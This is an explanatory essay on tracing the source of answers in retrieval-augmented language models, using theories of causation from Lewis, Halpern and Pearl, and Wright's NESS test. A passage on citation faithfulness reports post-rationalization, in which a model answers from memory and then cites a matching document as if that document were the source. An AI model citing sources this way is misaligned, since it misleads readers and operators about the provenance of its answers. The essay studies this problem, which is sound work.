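# Redundant causation: when the retrieved document and the model's memory would each give the same answer

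## What does it mean for an answer to have two sufficient sources?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a search system with a large language model to answer questions. A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In a RAG system, a retriever searches a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's help pages, for passages relevant to the user's question. The system adds those passages to the prompt, the text that the model continues, and the model then writes an answer. Many RAG systems cite sources for their claims so that readers can look them up.

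Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built a fairly typical pipeline of this kind for an experiment in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into 100-token chunks, retrieved the 30 best keyword matches for each question, and re-ranked them with another model. They then gave the top five, along with the question, to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers grounded in documents.

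A model's answer can draw on two sources of information. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) defines parametric knowledge as what a model learns in pre-training, and contextual knowledge as the information it sees at inference time, while producing an answer. Parametric memory, or simply memory, is what a model can answer from its weights with no retrieved document in the prompt. To test memory, an experimenter gives the model the question alone, in a closed-book run. An open-book run adds the document.

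*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses the capital of France to illustrate an experiment in which the question stays the same and only a one-sentence document changes. If the document reads "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", the model should answer Paris, which can only have come from memory. If the document reads "The capital of France is Tokyo", and the instructions tell the model to follow a relevant document even against its own knowledge, it should answer Tokyo, which can only have come from the document. If the document reads "The capital of France is Paris", the model answers Paris, which is in the document but is also the answer the model would have given without it.

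An open-book run like this one is a redundant case because the document alone, or the model's memory alone, would also have produced the answer. We can't tell where "Paris" came from by looking at the question, the document or the answer, even though this seems like an ordinary factual matter.

### Four combinations of document and memory

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sort questions with two tests. To test memory, they ask the model each question several times with no document, and count the question as within its memory if the share of correct answers passes a threshold. To test the document, they ask GPT-4o whether the retrieved passages contain or directly imply the correct answer. Together, the tests give four categories, whose names and examples are adapted below to the question of where an answer came from.

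| | Memory alone would give the answer | Memory alone would not give it |
|---|---|---|
| **Document alone would give the answer** | *Redundant*: the document reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the closed-book answer is Paris | *Document only*: the document names the mayor of a small French town, and the closed-book answer is a wrong name |
| **Document alone would not give it** | *Memory only*: the document is about Ottawa, and the closed-book answer is Paris | *Neither*: the document is about the town's church, and the closed-book answer is a wrong name |

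A closed-book run, in which the model answers without the document, tests memory by the model's output. The document can't be tested the same way, because removing the weights would leave no model to run. Its sufficiency has to be judged from the text, by asking whether a competent reader who didn't know the fact would find it there. A model can still answer wrongly from a passage that passes this test. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave wrong answers to a non-trivial share of questions even when the prompt held everything needed to answer them.

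When tracing the source of an answer, a document's sufficiency should be judged against the answer the model gave, whether true or false. Joren and colleagues call a document sufficient if it permits some plausible answer to the question, and they deliberately include wrong answers, so the sentence about Tokyo is sufficient on their definition. It is not sufficient on the test that Sun and colleagues use, which counts only the correct answer. If a document names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the model would have answered Sydney unaided, the mistake has two sufficient sources, just as "Paris" does. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) has a label for questions on which memory and document are both wrong, but it covers both shared and different errors, and only shared errors are redundant.

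In a conflict case the document and memory give different answers, such as Tokyo and Paris. Judged by the correct answer, the Tokyo document belongs in the memory-only cell with the Ottawa document, although the Tokyo document contradicts memory and the Ottawa document has no bearing on the question. The source is much easier to identify in a conflict case, because a model that answers "Tokyo" almost certainly got it from the document. In the redundant case both sources give the same answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when reading and recall would yield equally plausible text, inspecting the text cannot tell them apart. They argue that deployed systems in search, customer support and medical question answering nevertheless assume that an answer consistent with the document came from the document.

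The bottom right cell of the table, where neither source suffices alone, also includes questions that the two sources can answer together. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes four relations between memory and document: supportive, complementary, conflicting and irrelevant. In its complementary example, the model's memory contains the fact that the earth is spherical, the document adds that Z-man was born on earth, and the question is the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. Sun and colleagues treat a question as answerable when at least one source contains the answer, so they would train the model to reply "I don't know" to a question like this. Joren and colleagues give some reason to think that such questions are not rare. The models they tested were often right with insufficient documents, even on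 questions they could not answer closed-book. Some of those answers combined a partial document with memory. Others were lucky guesses, for example on yes/no questions, where a guess succeeds half the time.

How many questions have two sufficient sources depends on the model and the retriever. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Sun and colleagues counted 2,225 redundant questions out of about 11,300 for LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. For the larger LLaMA-2-13B, they counted 3,669 out of about 11,100, while document-only questions fell from 4,391 to 2,809. As one would expect, when the retriever stays the same, a model with more knowledge in its weights turns document-only questions into redundant ones, and today's leading models hold far more than either of these. Yu and colleagues point out that the overlap also arises because retrievers often search collections that cover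 the same texts the models trained on.

Sun and colleagues call the redundant case the "most ideal but trivial scenario". That is fair for their purpose of teaching a model when to decline, since any correct answer will do in this case, and their measures of how well a model handles retrieval use only memory-only and document-only questions. But the redundant case is difficult for anyone who wants to know the source of the answer. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), existing methods for tracing answers to documents fail precisely when the document overlaps with what the model already knows.

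### Support and provenance

Much of the confusion over sources arises because researchers have used the word "attribution" for two different relations. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates them. *Corroborative* attribution is about whether a source supports a piece of the answer. The comparison may be strict (the source contains the same words), looser (the answer is a valid paraphrase of something in the source) or logical (the answer follows from the source). *Contributive* attribution is about how much the source contributed to the model producing the answer.

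Worledge and colleagues define the corroborative relation as a yes-or-no function of the source and the answer, with no mention of the model. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" therefore supports the answer "Paris" whichever model produced it. The contributive relation is specific to one model. Their main definition concerns training texts, and compares the model with the same model trained without the text in question. In an appendix they sketch a version that fits RAG, based on what the output would be if the source had not been in the prompt. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "contributive attribution" more coarsely, for whether an answer was driven by evidence in the prompt or by parametric memory.

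A document supports, or corroborates, an answer when it states or entails that answer. The answer's provenance is the source that actually produced it. In the France example, the document clearly supports the answer, but the answer's provenance is unknown.

Wallat and colleagues make the same distinction for citations. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the document was also retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a document reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin". A model may use the document and cite it. It may also answer from memory, then search the prompt for a matching passage and cite the same document. They call this second process post-rationalization. The two outputs are identical, including the citation number. A model that answers from memory may also carelessly cite a passage about Berlin's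 nightlife, but a checker can catch that error. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimates from a controlled test that roughly one in seven citations are unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

The causal clause is the most important part of this definition, and it is hard to apply when the sources are redundant. Wallat and colleagues propose a partial test in which someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, and the model should then either give a different statement or reach the same statement by a different process, such as falling back on memory. This allows for a document that produced "Paris" even though the model would have answered "Paris" without it. That seems right, but it means that an unchanged answer no longer counts against the document, so the test has to look at the process inside the model. Philosophers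 of causation have worked for decades on what "causal effect" should mean when a substitute cause is available.

### Who needs to know the source

People ask where an answer came from for different reasons, and the France example pulls those reasons apart.

Suppose a reader sees the answer "Paris" with a citation, wants to know whether it is true, and finds the supporting sentence on the cited page. That support is enough for her purpose, and Worledge and colleagues list question answering among the uses that call only for corroborative attribution. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue instead, in *Cited but Unused*, that a passage which agrees with a claim it did not produce sends the reader to "evidence lacking confirmatory power". That is too general, because a reliable page confirms that Paris is the capital however the model got the answer. Their worry does hold in a narrower case.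 If the model already had its answer and picked the one passage out of five that matched, the match tells the reader little about the other four, any of which might contradict it. Provenance also matters to a reader who never opens the page and takes the citation itself as a sign that the answer came from there. Wallat and colleagues have a similar reader in mind when they discuss law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that checking a claim against them is hard.

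The operator of the system wants to know instead whether correcting a page will change the answer. Suppose France moved its seat of government to Lyon and the operator updated the page. Even if the operator knew for certain that the old page had produced "Paris", the new page might not produce "Lyon", because it would conflict with the model's memory. Tests of such conflicts are more informative than the earlier run. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* looks at questions that a model answers correctly without any document. When the experimenters added wrong passages, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, fell to between 20% and 32% on three test sets. The paper treats this as a weakness, since the passages were wrong. For an operator who has just corrected a page, the same figures are mostly good news, because the model usually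 dropped its old answer, though it kept that answer in up to a third of cases.

The wording of the request also affects which source the model should use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) considers a document that names David Nutter as director of the film *Supercock*, where the model's training points to Gus Trikonis. The model should answer Nutter if the prompt begins "Based on this document" and Trikonis if it begins "Based on your own knowledge". The paper also ties a model's resistance to a document to how often and how consistently the fact appeared in its training data. The capital of France presumably appeared often and consistently, so it is a poor guide to how the model will treat a page about opening hours.

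Finally, an evaluator who wants to know what retrieval adds compares the accuracy of open-book and closed-book runs over a whole set of questions. This doesn't require knowing where any single answer came from, but the closed-book score needs careful interpretation. When Joren and colleagues withheld the documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer any of the questions; with documents, it declined 18.6% of them. Part of the gain from retrieval may therefore be a greater willingness to answer, and a refusal is weak evidence that the weights lack the fact. The model answers the France question correctly with or without the document, so the evaluator records a gain of zero whether the model read the answer or recalled it.

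## Why does removing one source at a time find no cause?

In everyday life, people usually judge that X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Lawyers call this the but-for test. To apply it to a RAG system, an experimenter deletes the retrieved document, reruns the model and checks whether the answer changes.

An equation shows why the test fails in the redundant case. Let C (for context) be 1 if the prompt contains a document that states the answer, and 0 if it does not. Let M be 1 if the model holds the answer in memory, and let A be 1 if the model gives the answer. When either source is enough,

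A = C or M

where "or" means that A is 1 if at least one of C and M is 1. In the France example all three are 1. If C changes to 0, A is still 1 because of M, so the document is not a but-for cause of "Paris". If M changes to 0, A is still 1 because of C, so memory is not a but-for cause either. Yet if both change to 0, so does A. The two sources together account for the answer, and the test finds that neither caused it.

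Models assign probabilities to answers, so a more realistic version replaces the ones and zeros with numbers. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Document | Memory | A in the equation | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.02 |
| present | absent | 1 | 0.97 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.90 |
| present | present | 1 | 0.98 |

Starting from the bottom row, removing the document lowers the value by 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08, and removing memory lowers it by 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. Removing both lowers it by 0.96, more than ten times the sum of the separate losses. This gap is usually measured by the interaction, 0.98 − 0.97 − 0.90 + 0.02 = −0.87. Starting from the top row, the document alone adds 0.95 and memory alone adds 0.88. These gains sum to 1.83, but having both sources adds 0.87 less than that because they are substitutes. An experimenter who reported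 only the 0.08 might conclude that the document hardly mattered, although the document alone raises the value from 0.02 to 0.97. Shapley values can divide the 0.96 fairly between the sources, but they don't show which source the model used.

In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, the philosopher David Lewis (1986) proposed that an effect that happens by chance depends causally on another event if its chance would have been much less without that event, where "much less" means less by a large factor. A fall from 100% to 10% counts, and so does a fall from 1% to 0.1%. Removing the document divides the probability of "Paris" by about 1.09, and removing memory divides it by about 1.01, while removing both divides it by 49. Under this rule, the answer depends heavily on the pair but not on either source alone.

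Lewis was content with that result because the pair is the cause, so the effect still has an explanation. The result is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know where "Paris" came from. By this reasoning, "from the document and memory together" would be true even if the model had ignored the document completely.

Reading the 0.08 as roughly the chance that the document made the difference in this particular run assumes a hidden fact about what would have happened without the document. Lewis rejects an objection of this form because it assumes such a fact, but for a language model the fact partly exists. If the system always picks the most likely token, chance plays no role and the table reduces to the equation. If it samples, the random number it used can be saved and reused in a run without the document. With these figures, though, the second run would still give "Paris" about nine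 times in ten.

### Chains of dependence

Lewis knew that the but-for test fails when there is a backup cause, and his original theory includes a remedy. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts from statements of the form "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". Roughly, such a statement is true if e also does not occur in the possible situations that lack c but are otherwise most like the actual one. In that case e *depends causally* on c. Dependence is enough for causation but not required, because one event also causes another if a chain of events leads from the first to the second and each depends on the one before.

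The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the remedy with two assassins who both aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B would otherwise have fired, but holds back when he sees A pull the trigger. The death does not depend on A's taking aim, since B would have killed the dictator anyway. But it does depend on A's bullet in mid-air, because by then B has already given up, and the bullet depends on A. So there is a chain of dependence from A to the death and none from B. This argument requires that when we suppose the bullet was missing, we keep the earlier history as it was, including B's decision. Philosophers call this early preemption, because the main process cuts off the backup before the effect happens.

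A language model could work in the same way. It computes each token in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Suppose that a model finds "Paris" in the document in an early layer, and that this switches off a process that would have recalled the capital from the weights. By a middle layer, the model holds a copy of "Paris" from the document. Deleting the document doesn't change the answer, because recall then goes ahead. But erasing the copy in the middle layer, after recall has been switched off, would stop the model from answering "Paris". The answer depends on the copy and the copy depends on the document, so the document is a cause and memory is a backup. If recall instead switched off reading, deleting the document would still leave the answer unchanged, but memory would be the cause and the document the backup.

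Chains of dependence do not help in late preemption, where the backup keeps going until the effect happens. In Ned Hall's example, Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw was the cause. But the shattering doesn't depend on her throw, or on her rock in mid-flight, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway.

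The nearest equivalent among language models is one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the document in the prompt, it copies "Paris" in its first sentence and stops. Without the document, it would work through what it knows about France and reach "Paris" in its third sentence. If a researcher interrupts the copying at any point, the model still reaches "Paris" by the slower route, so no chain of dependence leads from the document to the answer.

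One reply is that the slower route would have given a different answer, with other words and a later "Paris", so the answer the model actually wrote did depend on the document. This treats the effect as *fragile*, meaning that any change in its timing or manner makes it a different event. Lewis declined to adopt this reply as a general policy. If a man eats a large dinner and then poisoned chocolates, the dinner slows the poison and slightly changes the death. By a strict enough standard, the dinner is then a cause of his death, which seems wrong.

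Removal tests on language models have the same problem. If the effect is the exact wording of the answer, or its exact probability, then a comma in the instructions is probably a cause of it, and so is an irrelevant passage about Ottawa. A drop of 0.08 is hard to interpret without knowing how far the probability moves when the experimenter deletes an irrelevant passage. Even that comparison may not settle whether the document was a cause, because, as Lewis later conceded, a genuine preempting cause can also make only a minute difference. For a fact as familiar as the capital of France, the drop from removing the document could be far below 0.08.

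In the 1986 postscripts Lewis tried another repair, which he called quasi-dependence. In a scene where Suzy throws exactly as before and Billy is absent, the shattering does depend on her throw. If the process from throw to shattering is the same in both scenes, and whether a process is causal depends only on its own character and the laws of nature, then her throw caused the shattering in the original scene too. A researcher reasons in much the same way if she uses questions that only the document can answer to learn what reading looks like inside a model, then finds the same pattern in a redundant run and concludes that the answer came from the document. Lewis later abandoned the idea, mainly because of cases in which both processes run to the end.

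### When neither process stops the other

A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both orders and advance. When orders conflict, the soldiers obey the higher rank. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, credits the example to Bas van Fraassen and concludes that the soldiers advanced because of the major, whose order *trumps* the sergeant's. Yet the sergeant's order may have travelled all the way through the soldiers' ears and brains, exactly as it would have if the major had been silent. It would therefore count as a cause by quasi-dependence, which Lewis thinks is the wrong verdict. Jonathan Schaffer discovered cases of this kind. His *Trumping Preemption* (2000) imagines a law of magic by which the first spell cast on any day takes effect at midnight.

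Instructions in a prompt can create a similar ranking, as when Afendulev and colleagues ranked a relevant document above the model's own knowledge. A model that follows such an instruction might both read and recall the capital, carry both results to a late layer, and use the document's whenever they differ. If both results are "Paris", the document corresponds to the major and memory to the sergeant. Instructing the model to use its own knowledge would reverse the ranks. On Lewis's view, the document caused the answer under the first prompt and memory caused it under the second, although both answers are "Paris" and removing either source alone would change neither answer.

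Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, disputes this verdict, arguing that there is little reason to treat trumping as a kind of preemption. If he is right, a rule that the document wins conflicts would not by itself show that the document alone produced an answer when there was no conflict, just as the soldiers never had to choose between conflicting orders. Lewis also admits that the major's voice might block the sergeant's signal somewhere in a soldier's brain, which would make this an ordinary case of one process cutting off another. That is hard to check in soldiers, but a researcher can at least look for such blocking in a language model.

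In symmetric overdetermination, two or more sufficient causes run to completion and nothing ranks one above another, as when several members of a firing squad hit the heart at once. In the language-model version, reading and recall each add enough to an internal score for "Paris" to make it the top answer on their own, and no rule favours either. In 1973 Lewis set such cases aside as "useless as test cases" because he had no firm opinion about them. By 2000 his position was that one might say that each is a cause or that neither is, but not that only one is. On that view, the symmetric version of "Paris" cannot be labelled just "document" or just "memory".

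Other philosophers have been more willing to take a side. Schaffer describes a split between individualism, which holds that each of the two events is a cause, and collectivism, which holds that only the pair is. He lists several philosophers whose intuitions favour individualism, and complains that there has been little substantive discussion of the question.

By 1986 Lewis had partly changed his mind, after the philosopher Martin Bunzl pointed out that realistic cases often contain an intermediate event that the two causes produce jointly. Lewis's example is a neuron that fires vigorously when two others stimulate it and feebly when only one does. The vigorous firing depends on both, so if a further neuron's firing depends on it, each of the original two is a cause by the chain rule. The internal score for "Paris" could play the same role. Suppose that reading adds 6 points to the score,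 recall adds 5, and "Paris" needs 4 to win. The score of 11 depends on both sources, but it is less clear whether the answer depends on that score. Lewis has to assume that, without the vigorous firing, the neuron would not have fired at all, rather than firing a little less strongly. If the alternative to a score of 11 is no score, "Paris" loses and each source counts as a cause. If the alternative is a score of 10, "Paris" still wins and the chain is broken. Lewis thought it natural to assume no firing in the neuron case, but he accepted that in some cases there is no right answer about what the alternative would be.

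### Varying the document instead of deleting it

If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have made practically no difference. Lewis based his 2000 theory of causation on this kind of difference. An *alteration* of an event is a version of it, or a close substitute, that differs slightly in when or how it happens. One event *influences* another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the first would have led to differing alterations of the second. On this theory, one event causes another if a chain of influence connects them. Small changes to Suzy's aim or timing change how the bottle breaks, but the same changes to Billy's throw do not.

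Lewis's theory suggests a better experiment than deletion. An experimenter keeps the question and model the same but rewrites the document to name Lyon, then Marseille, then Versailles. If the answer changes to match each time, the document influences the answer, and by that theory it was also a cause of "Paris" in the original run. Experimenters call each such change value substitution. It is more informative than deletion because it turns a redundant case into a conflict case, where the document and the model's memory give different answers. The answer may match many rewrites or only a few, so the result comes in degrees.

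It is also unclear how distant an alteration may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Billy would have influenced the shattering if he had thrown earlier than Suzy, and that the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant if he had shouted a different order before the major spoke. Lewis has to reply that these alterations are too distant to matter, which requires some measure of distance. There is no agreed measure for documents either. "The capital of France is Tokyo" changes only one word, but it contradicts almost everything the model learned about France and Japan. Versailles is a much more plausible substitute, since French kings once governed from there. Suppose a model answers "Versailles" when the document names Versailles but still answers "Paris" when it names Tokyo. The document then influences the answer if only the first rewrite counts as near, and does so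 much less if both count. Lewis acknowledged a similar problem. When a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a thick wall with a window behind it, he wrote, whether the catch saved the window depends on whether "we may be in a mood" to count far-fetched paths for the ball. An experimenter can reasonably choose a range of rewrites to suit the purpose, but the verdict then applies to that range.

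A second objection, from Schaffer, is harder to avoid. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, describes it with two magicians. Merlin has only one spell available, which turns a prince into a frog. Morgana has many spells but only watches while he casts it. If she had acted, the prince would have become something else, so her watching seems to influence the result, although Merlin's spell turned him into a frog. Collins does not find the example decisive, because one might say that Morgana did cause the change by omission.

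A language model could answer from memory and use the document only as a check, switching to the document's value when the two disagree. Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in the document would then change the answer to "Lyon", and any other replacement would change the answer to match. The document has complete influence over the answer, yet in the original run it contributed only by not disagreeing with memory. Someone who counts omissions as causes may accept that the document was a cause in that run, but most readers would understand "the answer came from the document" to mean something more than that.

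Under the definitions of actual cause that followed Lewis's, including Halpern and Pearl's and the NESS test, whether a source is a cause depends instead on what it does when other facts are held fixed.

### Taking away memory

Half of the table at the start of this section describes a model without the fact in its weights. Deleting a fact from a trained model is much harder than deleting a document.

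According to *Causation As Influence*, when we suppose that a cause is absent, we imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no fragment or approximation left behind. But a model's weights do not store "The capital of France is Paris" as a separate entry that someone could erase. In training, the model also learned that the French president lives in Paris, that the national assembly meets there, and thousands of other things from which a competent reader could work out the capital. It is unclear whether these should stay when the fact is removed. Lewis discusses a similar puzzle in the 1986 postscripts, where he asks whether we must keep the firms that came into existence because of a depression when we suppose the whole depression away to find out which bankruptcies it caused. He warned that "the farther we depart from actuality, the more we lose control over our counterfactuals".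 A model that had learned everything about Paris except that it is the capital would be very different from any existing one.

Experimenters therefore need stand-ins for a model that lacks the fact, and each stand-in changes something else too. An older model, trained before an event, lacks knowledge of it. It can show how a model reads the name of a mayor elected last month, but not how one reads the capital of France, and it may be worse at reading documents in general. A model whose weights a researcher has edited to suppress or replace one fact stays closer to the original, but the edit may leave traces of the old fact or disturb related ones. Replacing Paris with Lyon also creates a conflict where the experimenter wanted an absence. Invented entities require no change to the weights. If the document contains "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk", the answer can come only from the document.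 But this tests a different question, and a model may well read more closely when a name is unfamiliar than when it could already predict the sentence.

Lewis's theory is about events, and the relevant event here is the model's *recalling* Paris in this run. A model can store a fact without recalling it. The stand-ins (older models, edited models and invented entities) all remove the stored fact, and the recall goes with it. Blocking recall in a single run while leaving the weights intact would fit the theory better, but it requires knowing where in the model the recall happens.

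In the invented example, the experimenter can measure 0.98 and 0.90 on the actual model, with and without the document, but the figures 0.97 and 0.02 have to come from a stand-in. The loss from removing the document, 0.08, therefore doesn't depend on the stand-in, while the loss from removing memory, the loss from removing both and the interaction all do. Suppose the experimenter used an older model that reads less well and gave "Paris" from the document alone with a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.97. The loss from removing memory would rise from 0.01 to 0.18, and the interaction would shrink from −0.87 to −0.70. Memory would then appear to matter more than the document, only because the stand-in was worse at reading.

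## What do theories of actual causation say when either source would do?

The removal test compares only a model's inputs and outputs. Theories of actual causation, which deal with the causes of one particular event, also use the steps in between, so they need a way to represent those steps. Most recent theories use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables connected by equations. The best-known definition of actual causation is in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, which divides the variables into two kinds. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the causal model and cover background conditions, such as whether the wood in a forest is dry enough to burn. Endogenous variables each have an equation that gives their value from the values of other variables. If no variable affects itself through a loop, the values of the exogenous variables determine the values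 of all the endogenous ones.

In the earlier equation A = C or M, where A is the answer, C the document and M the model's memory, the equals sign works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Forcing C to 0 means recomputing A, but forcing A to 0, perhaps by blocking the word "Paris" from the output, leaves C and M as they were. Forcing a variable in this way is an *intervention*, which replaces that variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone, because each equation should describe a separate mechanism that one could change without disturbing the rest.

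### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and repaired it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. In all three versions, an event X is an actual cause of an event E if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X and E both happened.
- AC2: if X had been different, E would not have happened, under some set of circumstances that the definition allows.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

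AC3, the minimality condition in the Halpern-Pearl definition, excludes irrelevant events from a cause. If someone drops a lit cigarette and sneezes, and a fire starts, the sneeze is not part of the cause. The versions of the definition differ in which circumstances AC2 lets us consider when testing whether the effect depends on the cause.

The 2005 version allows us to set other variables to values they did not actually have, under two conditions. First, with those variables changed, E must fail when X changes. Second, with X at its actual value, E must still happen whether we make all or only some of those changes, even if we also reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

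To apply this to the document in A = C or M, we set M to 0, although it was really 1. A is then 0 if C is 0 and 1 if C is 1. With C at 1, A stays 1 when M goes back to its real value. The document meets both requirements, so it is a cause of "Paris". The same steps with C and M swapped show that memory is a cause too.

The 2005 version added the requirement about making only some of the changes, to fix a problem Hopkins and Pearl had found. In their example, one man loads a gun that nobody fires, another gunman kills the prisoner, and the 2001 version counts the loading as a cause of the death. The same thing could happen in a RAG system. Suppose one passage names the planet where Z-man was born, the model doesn't know that planet's shape, and another passage states the shape of Z-man's planet. The 2001 version counts the birthplace passage as a cause of the answer, because it would have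 mattered if the model had known the shape and the other passage had been missing. The 2005 version doesn't, because the birthplace passage produces no answer if only the other passage is missing and the model still doesn't know the shape.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made AC2 much simpler. One may still hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. In the France example M was 1, so whether we hold it at 1 or leave it alone, changing C to 0 leaves A at 1. Neither the document nor memory is therefore a cause by itself. Changing both makes A 0, and changing only one doesn't, so the pair is a cause and each source is *part* of a cause. The 2005 version thus gives the answer of the individualists Schaffer described, and the 2015 version gives that of the collectivists.

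This disagreement is smaller than it looks. Halpern writes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his newer definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) reports that he later suggested treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms, which would make the versions agree about "Paris". But the distinction is useful for RAG because it separates redundant sources from complementary ones. When the model needs both the document and its memory to work out the answer, the equation is A = C *and* M, and each source is a full cause under every version. The 2005 definition also calls each source a cause when the two are redundant, whereas the 2015 definition calls each only part of a cause.

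Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility to these verdicts. A cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the effect depends on that cause. Something that isn't a cause has degree 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. The answer "Paris" depends on the document only if memory is removed, so the document has degree 1/2, and so does memory. If the retriever had returned five passages that each named Paris, memory and each passage would each have degree 1/6.

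A cause's degree depends on how many substitutes it had, so 1/2 does not mean that half of the answer came from the document. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, whereas shares of a whole would add up to 1. An extra passage naming Paris would lower the document's degree even if the model did not use that passage.

### Two fires and the NESS test

Halpern and Pearl take an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright in which two fires are advancing on a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. They expect many juries to call fire A the actual cause, although fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. If the fires had instead merged and reached the house together, neither would be a cause under the but-for test, because the other would have been enough to destroy the house. Whoever lit one fire could then escape liability by pointing to the other.

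Wright's remedy is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the effect, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it. For the merged fires, one such set contains fire A, dry timber and oxygen. Without fire A, the set is not sufficient to burn down the house. Fire B isn't in that set, so it can't make fire A unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to fire B, so both fires are causes.

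This seems to make fire B a cause even when fire A arrives first, because one could infer from fire B, dry timber and oxygen that the house would burn. Wright answers that the set must be *causally* sufficient, which means that every condition in the "if" part of a causal law held and that the law led directly to the effect. A fire burns a house only if it reaches the house while it is still standing, and fire B did not.

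Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, formalizes Wright's account by treating each structural equation as a set of causal laws. A set of actual values is sufficient for the effect if the effect's equation gives that result whatever values the other variables take. X is a *direct* NESS cause if some set of actual values is sufficient with X but not without it, and X is a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes connects it to the effect. In A = C or M, C = 1 is sufficient by itself, since A is then 1 whatever M is, and the empty set is not sufficient. So the document is a cause, and by the same argument so is memory.

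The NESS definition needs no claim about what would have happened otherwise, which is why Wright preferred it to counterfactual accounts. Beckers thinks this makes it too broad. In one of his small models, setting C to 1 produces the effect through an intermediate variable, but setting C to 0 would have produced it directly, and NESS still counts C as a cause. His own definition therefore also requires that some alternative value of the cause would not produce the same effect by the same route or by part of it. The document meets this condition in the simple model, because its absence does nothing to produce "Paris", which memory produces on its own.

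For A = C or M, a researcher who reports the pair as the cause and one who reports each source as a cause may have the same information about the run. Künnemann (2017), in *Sufficient and necessary causation are dual*, calls a set of variables a necessary cause if changing the whole set would remove the effect, and a sufficient cause if keeping the set as it is guarantees the effect. For an "or" equation, the smallest necessary cause is the pair, and each source alone is a sufficient cause. For an "and" equation, it is the other way round. Künnemann proves that a complete list of either kind of cause can be converted mechanically into a list of the other.

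### When the document switches recall off

In the earlier example of early preemption, finding "Paris" in the document stops the model from recalling it. To describe such a model, let R be 1 if recall happens in this run, and write

R = M and not C

A = C or R

Recall happens only if the fact is in memory and no document has supplied it. In the actual run C = 1 and M = 1, so R = 0 and A = 1.

Deleting the document still doesn't change the answer, because R becomes 1. But R is now one of the variables, and its actual value was 0, so under the 2015 definition we can hold it at 0. With R held at 0 and C changed to 0, the second equation gives A = 0. This satisfies AC2, and the document is a cause by itself.

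Memory is not a cause, so the document is the only one. Changing M to 0 leaves R at 0 and A at 1, because C is still 1, and holding C, R or both at their actual values makes no difference. Memory can't be part of a joint cause with the document either, because the document satisfies AC2 alone and AC3 rules out any larger set that includes it.

Under the other definitions, too, the document is the sole cause. Under the 2005 version, memory seems to qualify if we remove the document, since the answer then depends on M. But that version also requires "Paris" to survive when R is reset to its actual value of 0, and with no document and no recall it doesn't. Under NESS, C = 1 is sufficient for the answer, and memory could only act through recall, which never took place. The document also meets Beckers's extra condition, since without it the model would have reached "Paris" by a different route,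 through R. If memory instead switches off reading, the roles in the equations are reversed and memory is the sole cause.

Memory would still have guaranteed the answer here, because with M = 1 the model gives "Paris" whether or not there is a document. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) uses a definition of "sufficient cause" that requires a candidate both to guarantee the effect under every background and to be at least part of an actual cause. Memory meets both requirements in A = C or M, but only the first in the model with R.

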